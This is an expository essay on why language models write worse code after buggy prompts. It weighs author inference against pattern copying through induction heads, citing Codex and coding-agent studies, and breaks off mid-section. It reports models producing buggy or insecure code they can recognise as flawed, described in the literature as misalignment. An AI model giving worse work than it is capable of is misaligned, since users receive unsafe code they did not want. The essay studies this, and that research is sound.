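# Why language models write worse after weak prompts: author inference or surface pattern continuation

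## What happens after a weak prompt, and the terms needed to discuss it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given an opening passage, called the prompt, it computes the probability of each word or word fragment that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Prompt-matched quality* is the tendency of a model's output to be about as good or as bad as the text it continues, even when the model can do better. One explanation is that the model estimates how competent the writer is and continues as such a writer would. A competing explanation is that it extends the patterns in the text without estimating anything about the writer. The effect is easiest to see in computer code, because a program either passes its tests or fails them.

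The standard early demonstration comes from OpenAI's *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). The paper introduced Codex, a model trained on 159 GB of Python code from GitHub, where programmers publish their work. The researchers tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. For each problem, the model receives a function's name and docstring (a plain-language description of what the function should do) and has to write the rest. Automatic tests then check whether the function works.

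To test weak prompts, the team took 30 of these problems and wrote a subtly wrong solution to each. They then built prompts that ended with an unsolved problem. In one condition, three example problems with correct solutions came before it. In another, all three solutions had bugs, and a third condition had no examples. The team drew the examples at random from the 30 problems, excluding the one under test, and ran 158 problems in each condition. Some prompts also had a comment just before the final problem telling the model to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs".

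The bugs are easy to miss. One function in the published sample prompt should sort the letters inside each word of a sentence, but a one-character mistake makes it use the variable for the whole sentence instead of the one for the current word. The function still runs without errors and gives the right answer on the one-word examples in its docstring. Another function should list the planets between two given planets, but it returns nothing if the caller names the outer planet first.

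Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones. The comment asking for correct code helped a little but did not close the gap. The gap grew with model size, although McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inverse Scaling* that larger models still wrote more correct code in absolute terms. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones, but that comparison is harder to interpret because the three correct solutions show the model the format and the kind of task as well as a standard of work. The comparison between correct and buggy examples is better controlled, since both prompts show the same format and draw on the same 30 problems.

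### Could the model have done better?

Bad code after a weak prompt is of interest here mainly when the model is capable of writing better code, so "capable" needs a definition. Chen and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if it has the capacity to perform it, even if that capacity is latent. Either of two conditions is enough to show this. The first is that someone can get the model to perform the task by rewording the prompt, by a little extra training (far less than the original training), by altering the network directly, or by some other method that draws out an ability without adding one. The second is that the model succeeds at some other task that it could not do without this ability. Codex meets the first condition through a change of prompt, since it writes better code for the same problems when the three examples are clean instead of buggy.

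They also wanted to show misalignment, which they define as a model giving the user something worse than it could while being capable of telling when the user wants the better thing. The evidence for this second capability is weaker. In the appendix, they assume that a little training would easily teach the model to detect an instruction to write correct code, and they base their conclusion on that assumption. The test data OpenAI released, *code-align-evals-data* (2021), includes a test of the related ability to spot bugs, in which the model is given a faulty solution and has to print the line with the bug.

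People have disagreed about whether "misalignment" is the right word, but the choice of label does not bear on why the quality falls. Rohin Shah (2021), in the *Alignment Newsletter*, liked the experiment because the model "knows" how to do what the user wants but is not "motivated" to do it. A commenter objected that a model trained to find the most probable continuation is behaving as intended when it follows buggy code with more buggy code. Shah replied that he cares whether the model solves his problem, regardless of what it was trained to do, and that he was not ascribing goals to it. The two hardly differed on what such a model would do.

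A more serious objection is that the buggy prompts merely confuse the model because they are unusual. If such text was rare in Codex's training data, the model might do badly for the same reason it would do badly after gibberish, and it would then be unable to write good code after such a prompt. Chen and colleagues raise this themselves but think it unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub holds plenty of poor code and they designed the bugs to be common ones. These include loops that stop one step early and single-character typos, in code that compiles and often runs but returns a wrong answer.

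This reply is reasonable, but it rests on what the training data probably contain, not on a measurement. It is also more convincing for each bug than for the prompt as a whole. Off-by-one errors are common on GitHub, but three tidy textbook functions in a row, each with a careful docstring and a body that doesn't do what the docstring says, are presumably much rarer. A direct check would compare the buggy prompts with correct prompts that are just as unusual.

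### What later code models do

Codex is now obsolete; its largest version solved only 28.8% of the HumanEval problems on the first attempt. Newer models still show the effect, though less uniformly than the 2021 result might suggest.

*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) found this effect in the code models CodeGen and InCoder, and *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) found it in GPT-3.5. *Coding in a Bubble* (2026) studied the common task of fitting existing code into a new project, where the code may clash with its surroundings. GPT-4o produced a working result on the first attempt in 53.2% of cases when the code contained such clashes and in 68.7% when it did not. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 53.2% and 71.1%.

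The most recent evidence concerns coding agents, which are language models with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents the same task twice and changed only the security of nearby code. In the first of their two set-ups, the agent had to build a small web application in a project that already held up to five finished ones, none of which it needed for the task. Compared with an empty project, insecure existing applications lowered the share of correct and secure results by 3.4 percentage points on average across three models, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

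The second set-up used real C and C++ projects. The researchers cut out a passage where a memory error was possible, had the agent fill it in, and varied whether similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check. The effect was much larger than in the first set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a secure passage in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure and in 42% when it was not. The average gap across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, was 35.4 percentage points. Warnings again helped, but gaps of 11 to 32 points remained after either an instruction not to bring in bugs from existing code or a general reminder about security.

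Confusion at a strange prompt is a poor explanation for the flaws written in some of the insecure contexts, which were simply the project as its developers had left it. Sun and colleagues also had three of the agents review their own insecure passages for bugs, and in 69.9% of cases the agent identified the flaw it had just written. Asked in a separate conversation why they had written the code that way, the agents cited similar vulnerable code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence about what went on inside it, but the reviews do show that the agents knew enough to recognise most of the flaws.

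This carries over to Codex only in part, because security is only one part of quality. An agent working in a real project also has good reason to follow the code around it, since programmers generally want new code to match the old. The effect was far smaller when the neighbouring code was irrelevant to the task, and neighbouring code whose flaws could not arise in the new task made little consistent difference. This is some evidence against the view that bad code of any kind makes new code worse.

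*SoK* (2025), a survey of security problems in AI coding tools that also ran experiments, found no such effect. It showed models either the vulnerable or the repaired version of 200 functions, which covered 75 types of weakness. Models that saw the repaired version reproduced the vulnerability no less often, and the study concludes that modern models resist copying flaws from a single example. The number of examples may explain the different results. When Sun and colleagues told agents to follow the existing style, increasing the number of neighbours from one to five strengthened the effect in both directions. But the two studies also used different models and tasks, so this explanation is a guess.

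### How the models work and how researchers study them

All these systems are trained on *next-token prediction*. A token is a word, part of a word or a piece of punctuation. During training, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens in a stretch of real text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. This procedure does not reward good writing over bad. McKenzie and colleagues note that buggy code in the training text is more likely than clean code to be followed by more buggy code, so a model that predicts the bugs is doing its training task well. Both explanations of prompt-matched quality start from this feature of training.

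A *base model* has had only this training, and Codex counts as one. An *assistant model*, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a base model that developers have trained further to follow instructions and give helpful answers, often using human ratings. The distinction matters when comparing experiments because the further training pushes an assistant towards good work whatever the prompt looks like, so it may hide a tendency that is plain in the base model.

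The model is a stack of *layers*. It represents each token as a list of numbers, called *activations*, which each layer updates and passes to the next. An *attention head* is a component of a layer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Heads differ in which earlier tokens they draw on, and a model can have hundreds or thousands of them.

Researchers study this machinery in three main ways. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read some property from the activations, such as whether the code so far contains a bug. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. *Steering* means adding a chosen vector (a list of numbers) to the activations while the model runs, keeping the prompt the same, to see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Ablation* means switching off part of the network, such as one attention head, to see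 which behaviour depends on it.

### The two explanations

Suppose a Python file contains two badly written functions. The first should average a list of numbers, and the second should find the largest. Both have meaningless variable names and a loop that stops one item early, so it skips the last number. A third function follows with only a header and a docstring specifying the sum of the numbers, and the model has to write the body.

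*Author inference* is the view that the model estimates a hidden property of the writer, here competence, and that this estimate shapes everything it writes next. On this view, the faulty loops in the first two functions are evidence that a careless programmer wrote them. Careless programmers make many kinds of mistakes, so the model gives more probability to bad code in general. The third function might stop one item short like the others, but it might just as well add up the wrong variable or overwrite the running total instead of adding to it. The view requires only that something in the model's activations tracks the writer's skill and influences the output, not that the model pictures a person.

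*Surface continuation* is the view that the model copies or extends tokens, formats, errors and style in the context without estimating anything about a writer. The same faulty loop header has appeared twice in the file, each time near the top of a function that works through a list of numbers. When the model reaches the same point in the third function, it raises the probability of that header, and the new loop also stops one item short. The model repeats the meaningless variable names for the same reason. On this view, it would write the same code if the file were the work of a careless expert or had no author.

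The Codex experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations. Chen and colleagues scored each completion by whether it passed its tests, and the pass rate would fall under either explanation. It would help to know how the failed functions went wrong and whether their bugs resembled the ones in the prompt.

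## The case that the model infers how competent the author is

A large language model learns from text by millions of people whose knowledge and standards vary, but a single page is usually the work of one person or a few. Someone who gets a sum wrong in the first paragraph is more likely than the average writer to get one wrong in the fifth. A model can therefore predict the fifth paragraph better if it has inferred from the first four what sort of person is writing.

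Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, divides this idea into two claims: that language models, when predicting the next word, sometimes form approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and that these representations shape what the model writes, much as a person's beliefs and aims shape their writing. Author inference needs both claims, because an estimate of the author's competence would not affect the model's writing if the model never used it.

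To show how a model could learn this without author labels, Andreas built a miniature encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe a different set, and the rest believe both sets, including propositions that contradict each other. Each article lists ten propositions that its author believes. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the text of 10,000 articles that didn't identify their authors.

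When the network wrote articles, 31% were consistent with the first type of author, 33% with the second, and 36% only with the third. A probe on its activations at the fifth token of an article identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average activations for articles of the first type, it produced that type's propositions 89% of the time. So next-token prediction alone can lead a network to infer what type of author wrote a text and to use that inference when it continues the text. But Andreas designed the experiment so that the author's type was almost the only thing to learn, and the types differed in what they believed, not in how well they wrote.

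### The formula

The mathematics comes from work on a slightly different problem. *In-context learning* is the ability of a model to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. Shown "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, propose that the model does this by working out what kind of document it is reading. The kind of document is a *latent variable*, meaning a quantity that does not appear in the text but helps to predict it. They call it a concept. Putting "author" in place of "concept" gives the formula for author inference:

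p(next | context) = sum over all authors of [ p(next | author, context) × p(author | context) ]

The left-hand side is the probability of the next token, given the text so far. On the right, p(next | author, context) is the probability that a particular kind of author would write that token next. This term includes the context because even a known author writes different things in different places, and someone who has made a mistake once may well repeat it. The other term, p(author | context), is the *posterior*, the probability that this kind of author is writing, given the text so far.

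Bayes' rule gives the posterior for each kind of author. It multiplies the *prior*, which is how common that kind of author is in the training text, by the probability that such an author would have written the context, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

The formula follows from probability theory however authors are sorted into kinds, so it is not in dispute, although critics object that "author" can be defined to fit almost any result. The substantive claim is that something inside the network functions as the posterior over kinds of author.

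Xie and colleagues tested their version on artificial text. They set up five concepts, each with its own rules for which token tends to follow which, generated 1,000 documents from them (about 10 million tokens), and trained small models on these documents. Accuracy on a new prompt rose with the number of examples in it and with the length of each example. It did not rise when all the training text came from one concept, presumably because the model then had nothing to infer. Nor did it rise when the training text contained every possible pair of successive tokens in random order, so exposure to all the pairs was not enough. These results support the premise that training on a mixture of sources teaches a model to infer which source a text comes from.

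### A file by one of two programmers

Suppose that either a careful or a careless programmer wrote a Python file. Careful programmers make a mistake in 5% of functions and careless ones in 40%. Careful programmers write 80% of files, so the model's prior that the author is careful is 80%. Before the model has seen any functions, it predicts an error rate of 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%.

If the file opens with a flawed function, the odds that the author is careless rise from 1:4 to 2:1, a probability of two-thirds, because the careless programmer writes flawed functions eight times as often as the careful one (40% against 5%). The predicted error rate for the next function becomes one-third of 5% plus two-thirds of 40%, or about 28%.

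| Functions seen so far | Odds, careless to careful | Predicted error rate for the next function |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 12% |
| Three clean | about 1 to 16 | 7% |
| One flawed | 2 to 1 | 28% |
| Two flawed | 16 to 1 | 38% |
| Three flawed, one clean | about 81 to 1 | 40% |

The first flaw causes most of the drop in the author's estimated competence. A clean function is only weak evidence of competence, because careless programmers also write clean functions most of the time. It takes four to five clean functions to offset one flaw.

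The predicted rate cannot exceed 40%, however many flaws the file contains, because it is a weighted average of 5% and 40%. This ceiling depends on the mix of authors in the training data. If the data also included programmers who got 90% of their functions wrong, a long run of flaws would push the rate towards 90%. Testing the ceiling therefore requires knowing how good the authors in the training data were, as researchers do for some models trained on chess games or arithmetic.

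The calculation also simplifies by treating each function as an independent sample of its author's habits. Programmers repeat themselves, often by copying their own earlier code, so an author who has written one bad loop may write the same loop again far more often than 40% of the time. The formula's other term, p(next | author, context), can account for this repetition. Repeated errors are therefore compatible with author inference, but they can also be explained without any estimate of the author's skill.

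### The simulator view

The essay *Simulators* (2022), which an AI researcher published under the name Janus, reaches a similar position from long experience of writing with GPT-3. Janus compares the trained network to the laws of physics. Those laws govern a student taking an exam, but a failing grade measures the student's knowledge rather than physics. Janus calls the network a *simulator* and the writers and characters whose words it produces *simulacra*. A bad answer is evidence about the simulacrum that the prompt set up, and another prompt might set up a more capable one.

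Janus's essay argues that a predictive model can simulate agents "with any degree of optimality". The model's power sets an upper limit on how capable these agents can be, but there is no lower limit, because a capable model can still predict what an incompetent agent would do. On this view, a stronger model should be better at imitating a weak writer when the text seems to come from one. That fits the Codex experiment, where the gap between clean and buggy prompts grew with model size, although a stronger model might also be better at copying.

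Janus cites a user who told GPT-3 to simulate a "supersmart" version of itself and then got the correct answer. Scott Alexander, retelling the story on his blog Astral Codex Ten, adds that the user had first asked the question normally and got a dumb answer. According to Alexander, the model was completing a text about the question the first time and a text about a smart AI answering it the second time. The story illustrates the view well, but it is one user's anecdote, and any new wording might have improved the second answer.

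Janus thinks the picture of a prompt choosing from a stock of authors is incomplete. Almost every prompt is new, so the model has to construct a new writer. The prompt also changes as the model adds to it, so the simulated writer can drift. Much text depends on something other than the writer, as the year in a timestamp depends on the calendar. In fiction, the model has to simulate both the characters and an author whose intentions differ from theirs. A semi-literate letter in a novel is evidence of a semi-literate character, but the novelist may be very good, so a model that took every clumsy passage as a sign of a clumsy author would predict the next chapter badly.

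Xie and colleagues found that their models failed to learn from examples when the prompt came from a concept absent from training. This is in some tension with Janus's expectation that large models can handle combinations nobody has written down. The tested models were tiny and trained on only five concepts, so the results are weak evidence about the limits of GPT-3. But if GPT-3 fails in the same way, a prompt that no real author would have written might produce poor work for a reason unrelated to anyone's competence.

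The simulator view was about base models. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends it to assistants. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. In the formula, post-training would shift the prior towards a competent author.

Such a shift would delay the effect of a weak prompt without removing it. If the prior for the careful programmer rises from 80% to 99%, one flawed function raises the predicted error rate only from about 5% to 8%, but three in a row raise it to 34%. This could explain why *SoK*, which showed models a single vulnerable example, got different results from Sun and colleagues, who used up to five. Copying could also explain the difference, since a model that copies patterns would presumably do so more readily after five examples than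 after one.

Later training may also do more than shift the prior. Anthropic, which develops Claude, considers it an open question whether longer and more intensive training of this kind makes models less like personas. If it does, an argument that assumes models imitate the writers of their training data applies less well to today's assistants than it did to Codex.

### What the view predicts

If the model estimates the author's general competence, flaws of one kind should make other kinds more likely. A loop that stops one item early should raise the chance of a missing input check, even though the two look nothing alike. In the worked example, suppose that careless programmers also leave out checks in 40% of functions and careful ones in 5%. A single bad loop then raises the predicted rate of missing checks from 12% to 28%, the same increase as for bad loops. This is the most distinctive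 prediction, because copying the loop would not produce a missing check.

The predicted rate should also level off as flaws accumulate. The second flaw adds less than the first, and by the fourth or fifth the rate has almost stopped changing. In the two-programmer example, the order of the functions makes no difference to an ideal reasoner. Order can matter for actual models, though. Xie and colleagues found that rearranging the same four examples changed a small model's accuracy by 10 to 40%. Some sensitivity to order is expected in their set-up, where the joins between examples are themselves unnatural text, but the result is still a reason not to take the exact figures literally.

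*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models a language model's belief in a persona as starting odds plus the evidence from each example, both on a logarithmic scale, which is the same calculation as in the table. But it gives additional examples less weight than an ideal Bayesian reasoner would, because earlier work showed that the benefit of extra examples follows a power law, with ever smaller gains. If competence behaves like these personas, a model's error rate should climb more slowly than the worked example implies.

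Finally, information about the author should affect the prediction in the same way as a sample of the author's work, because both enter the formula in the same place. If careless programmers write a certain kind of comment eight times as often as careful ones, that comment raises the predicted error rate from 12% to 28%, just as a flawed function does. A well-written docstring that careful programmers produce eight times as often would cancel a flaw. A line at the top of the file naming a distinguished author also counts as evidence, but its weight depends on how often such lines are true in the training data. People who call themselves experts on the internet are not always experts, so even an ideal reasoner might give the label little weight.

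### Signs of author estimates in trained models

The examples Andreas collects from real text are better evidence that models infer something about the author than that they estimate the author's skill. In one, Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. The value of a single unit in the network predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and setting that unit high or low controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote. This is good evidence that a network can learn a property of the writer without labels and then use it. But competence usually shows only indirectly, unlike the opinion a review is written to express.

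A case closer to a weak prompt comes from TruthfulQA (Lin et al., 2022), a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. With an ordinary prompt of unrelated questions and answers, about 38% of the model's answers were true. A prompt that credited the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience lowered it to under 20%. None of the prompts contained facts about the test questions, so the model could not have copied its answers.

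The professor prompt is hard to interpret because it also described a wish to give truthful answers, which makes it partly an instruction. The conspiracy prompt is more informative because it contained only samples of bad answers. The model then gave bad answers about other things, as the first prediction requires. However, the samples revealed a set of beliefs and perhaps a type of website, which don't establish how competent the author is, since a conspiracy theorist can be an excellent writer.

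Andreas also gives an example in which expertise does affect the output. In the prompt, Pat is watching a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum. When the prompt made Pat a physicist, GPT-3 wrote that Pat expected them to land together. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, it wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, and then corrected the mistake in the narrator's voice. So the model could represent what a less knowledgeable person would think and still give the right answer. But the text describes Pat explicitly, whereas author inference requires the model to infer the skill of a writer whom the text doesn't describe.

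More recent studies track how the estimate forms as a model reads. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) measures an assistant model's surprise at text written in the voice of a persona, where high surprise means that the model gave the actual next token a low probability. If the prompt sets up that persona in advance, surprise is low from the first token. With an ordinary prompt, it starts much higher and falls towards the same level over several dozen tokens. We would expect this pattern if a description of the author and a sample of the author's work supply the same information.

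The study calls its Bayesian reading speculative. Surprise would also fall if the model were only adapting to the vocabulary and rhythm of the text. Adaptation is a weaker explanation for the low surprise at the first token, because the persona has not yet written anything for the model to copy. But the prompt that sets up the persona may share some of the persona's vocabulary.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) looks for the estimate in the activations. It feeds an assistant model a growing list of first-person statements typical of one persona and measures how far the activations move towards that persona. It cannot check whether this movement follows Bayes' rule, because nobody knows a real model's prior over personas. The two-programmer calculation has the same problem when applied to a commercial model. Its figures of 80%, 20%, 5% and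 40% are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for a model trained on much of the internet.

### What the reward in training leaves open

Estimating an author's competence improves prediction only if different kinds of competence are correlated. Suppose that careful and careless programmers write loops at different standards but both leave out input checks in 12% of functions. A bad loop makes it more likely that the author is careless, but the predicted rate of missing checks stays at 12%. Training on such files would not teach a model to leave out more checks after a bad loop. How strongly skills are correlated in real text has to be measured, and it probably varies. Someone who misspells words may be an excellent mathematician, and a programmer writing in a second language may produce awkward comments and flawless code. Many files also have several authors, so the model can at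 best estimate the standard of the project.

Even where skills are correlated, the gain from inferring competence can be small. In the two-programmer file, knowing the author would reduce the uncertainty about whether the next function has a flaw from 0.53 bits to 0.42, where one bit is the uncertainty in a coin toss. That reduction is spread over all the tokens of a function, and estimating the author from the context achieves only part of it. Training does pick up small gains, and identifying the author also helps to predict names, layout and comments. But a network might learn to recognise a writer's style for those purposes without linking it to the quality of the work.

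Training also rewards accurate prediction regardless of how the network achieves it. A network could get some of the same improvement by raising the probability of a faulty loop whenever one had already appeared, without estimating the programmer's competence. Andreas expects learning to fail in some cases for a related reason. The network has to discover the hidden variable without labels and with few constraints on how it should affect the text, and in similar problems learning often settles on the wrong variable. He suggests that even a small number of documents annotated with their authors' beliefs and goals might help.

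Two networks can be about equally good at predicting text, which is what training rewards, and still differ considerably in how well they infer what lies behind it. Xie and colleagues compared transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with an older type called the LSTM. On held-out text from one of their artificial datasets, the LSTM predicted slightly worse than a 12-layer transformer, with a loss of 1.35 against 1.33. But when they had to infer the concept from examples in a prompt, the LSTM was right 96% of the time and the transformer 81%.

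## The case that the model continues patterns on the page

Much of any text repeats what came before it. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular training dataset, appear earlier in the same stretch of about 4,000 tokens. Common words such as "the" must account for a good part of that. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test, counting a token only if it followed the same preceding token earlier in the text. Such tokens still made up 31.7% of the 41.7 billion tokens in the study's training data.

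So a model that learns to copy can improve its predictions on up to a third of its training text, whoever wrote it. The gain from identifying the author in the two-programmer example was small by comparison. Researchers have also found parts of the network that do the copying.

### How an induction head copies a bug

The best understood of these parts is the *induction head*. Researchers at Anthropic first described it in very small models, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) later argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that it explains much of how larger models use their context. It relies on another attention head in an earlier layer, called a previous-token head, which adds to each token's activations a record of the token just before it. The induction head compares the current token with those records. Where it finds a match, it attends to (draws information from) the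 token carrying the record and raises the probability that the same token comes next. If B followed A earlier in the text, B becomes more likely the next time A appears.

Take the file with two flawed functions and a third that the model has to write. Suppose both existing functions contain the loop header `for i in range(len(x) - 1):`, which skips the last number in the list. The correct header would be `for i in range(len(x)):`. If we pretend that every symbol is one token, the copying goes like this:

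1. As the model reads the first two functions, the previous-token head marks each minus sign with the token before it, a closing bracket. It marks each 1 with a minus sign, and so on through the file.
2. In the third function, the model has got as far as `for i in range(len(x)`. The current token is a closing bracket. A second closing bracket would be correct here, and a minus sign would repeat the bug.
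3. The induction head matches the current bracket with the records on the two earlier minus signs, and raises the probability of a minus sign.
4. If the model picks the minus sign, that becomes the current token. The head now finds the two earlier 1s and promotes a 1, and then the rest of the header.

Closing brackets occur all over a Python file, with different tokens after them, so a head that matched only the current token would divide its attention among all of these places. But Olsson and colleagues' definition also covers heads that match several recent tokens, and such a head would match only the two places where `range(len(x)` has appeared before.

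The induction head is also only one influence on the next token. The docstring describes a sum of all the numbers, and most loops in the training data presumably have no "- 1", so other parts of the network should favour the correct bracket. The model repeats the bug when copying outweighs these other influences.

Olsson and colleagues found a similar error in ordinary prose. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" the first two times and by "Potter" the third. Their models got worse at predicting that "Potter" as induction heads formed during training, because they now predicted "Dursley" again.

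### Small models and large ones

The evidence that induction heads matter for in-context learning is much better for small models than for large ones. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models and measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. This advantage rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and induction heads formed in the same short period. Models with a single layer can't chain two heads together, and they showed neither change. When the researchers altered the design so that one layer could do both steps, single-layer models improved as well. They also switched off individual heads and found that almost all of the in-context learning in small attention-only models depended on induction heads.

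They had no such ablations for their full-scale models, the largest of which had about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They base their argument for these models on the timing, a few heads they observed at work, and the resemblance to small models. They rate this evidence as medium and correlational, and say other mechanisms may have formed in the same period.

Later work gives some reason for that caution. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, trained a model with 162 million parameters and tested whether it could reproduce exact sequences of random tokens from its context. Olsson and colleagues' measure levelled off after about 1.85 billion tokens of training, but exact copying stayed poor until 10 billion and improved sharply at 15 billion. So that measure is an imperfect guide to how well a model copies.

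In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) present a more direct challenge. They switched off attention heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters and tested the models on tasks that the prompt taught by example. They compared induction heads with *function vector heads*, which carry a compact representation of the task, such as "name the capital of this country". In models with more than a billion parameters, switching off induction heads hurt performance about as little as switching off random heads, as long as the main function vector heads stayed on. Switching off function vector heads hurt performance much more, and the difference grew with model size.

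This counts against the idea that induction heads account for most learning from examples. It is weaker evidence about copied bugs, because Yin and Steinhardt chose test questions whose answers did not appear in the prompt, so copying could not help. But a model could copy a faulty loop header that has already appeared twice. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, where copying does help, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in all but the smaller models, although this difference shrank with scale. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) also reports that removing induction heads does more harm later in the text, presumably because there is more to copy.

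Şahin and colleagues show that a model can learn abstract tasks with little copying. They trained a one-billion-parameter model without rewarding it for any token that it could have predicted by copying. Its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than an ordinary model's. Yet on 34 tasks that require an answer from outside the prompt, it scored 19.5%, close to the ordinary model's 20.6%. When the researchers made sure that the examples never happened to contain the right answer, it scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%, so some of the ordinary model's success had evidently come from copying answers. Finding induction heads in a model therefore doesn't rule out that it also uses a more abstract mechanism.

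### Repetition that owes nothing to a writer

The most direct evidence for copying comes from experiments on text that has no plausible author. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, repeated the sentence "Answer is A" in a prompt and measured the probability that LLaMA-7B, a base model, would write "A" after the next "Answer is". The probability rose from 0.03 to almost 1. The same thing happened in every model they tried, from 125 million to 65 billion parameters. It also happened with sequences of random tokens, where an author's competence can't explain the repetition.

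They then kept just two tokens of each random sequence the same across repetitions and replaced the rest with new random tokens each time. After several repetitions, the probability of the second token following the first rose from about 0 to 0.4 if the two were adjacent. It rose to about 0.2 if other tokens stood between them, and the number of tokens in between made little difference. The effect was stronger in larger models, so copying could explain why the Codex gap grows with model size just as well as author inference can.

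Yan and colleagues trace this tendency to the training text. In 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again. They also show that the tendency can lead to wrong answers. LLaMA-65B was asked to judge whether financial news was positive. After examples that repeated the pattern "Answer: True", it answered "True" for a sentence reporting that revenue had decreased by 5%. The model had apparently followed the link between "Answer:" and "True" and failed to account for the word "decreased".

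*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) shows the effect with a single word in speech models that can listen and talk at the same time. The experimenters inserted the word "purple", which had not come up in the conversation, and counted how often the model said it over the next 20 seconds. The more often they inserted it, the more often the model repeated it.

At the extreme, a model writes the same sentence again and again. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that repeating a sentence raises its probability more if the sentence was probable to begin with. If the same is true of code, a model should pick up a common bug, such as an off-by-one loop, more easily than a strange one. According to *Penalty Decoding* (2023), repetition has a strong effect when the model always takes the most probable token, and a weaker one when it picks tokens at random in proportion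 to their probability.

Induction heads don't explain all of this. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes another kind of loop in which attention collapses onto tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) located neurons involved in repetition. In Gemma-2B, they tended to be in the same layers as induction heads, but two other models showed no clear match. Networks also contain parts that work against copying, including a copy-suppression head that *From Copying to Composition* (2026) lists among the known mechanisms, so how much a model copies depends on the balance among these parts.

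A loop also differs from the drop in quality that needs explaining, because a model that follows a weak prompt usually writes something new, such as a function that doesn't appear earlier in the file. The repetition experiments establish that words on the page make the model more likely to repeat them, but they don't measure how much of the drop in quality this causes.

### Copying a meaning

Literal copying is also fragile. If the list in the third function is named `nums` instead of `x`, a head that needs an exact match on the last few tokens has nothing to match. Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads in large models match more loosely, so that something similar to A leads the model to predict something similar to B. They found that one head that copied random tokens could also follow a sentence across English, French and German, attending in each case to the word whose meaning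 came next.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that models divide copying between two sets of attention heads with little overlap. Token induction heads copy one token at a time. Concept induction heads copy whole words or names that span several tokens, and they attend to the end of the word, where the network tends to store its meaning. For example, "waxwing" may consist of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". When about to copy the word, a token head attends to "w" and a concept head attends to "wing".

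The researchers distinguished the two sets of heads by switching off each in turn. Without the main token heads, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy lists of nonsense, but it could still translate words and supply synonyms. Without the main concept heads, it had trouble with translations, synonyms and antonyms, but it copied nonsense as well as before. Two other models gave similar results, but those for a fourth were less clear.

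They also asked models to copy whole passages with 32 token heads switched off. Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence that it had previously copied word for word. Llama-3-8B was given a short Python loop that collected every second item of a list, and rewrote it as a list comprehension, which does the same job in one line. Both models kept most of the meaning but not the exact wording.

Perhaps a mistake can carry over in the same way as a meaning. After reading two loops that skip the last item, the model might write a `while` loop that also skips it but shares no tokens with them beyond the basics of Python. A researcher who compared the code line by line would find no copying and might conclude that the model had made a new error. This is speculative, because nobody has shown that the same heads carry a flaw in a program's logic. Feucht and colleagues used names to identify their concept heads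 and single words to test them, and the rewritten loop is only one example of output.

### Carrying over a rule

A model can also pick up a rule from its prompt and apply it to a new case. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave six models sums whose answers were all too high by one, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and then asked for 3+3. All six learned to answer 7, and the best were nearly perfect after eight examples. None of the examples had the same answer as the final sum, so the models could not have succeeded by repeating an earlier answer.

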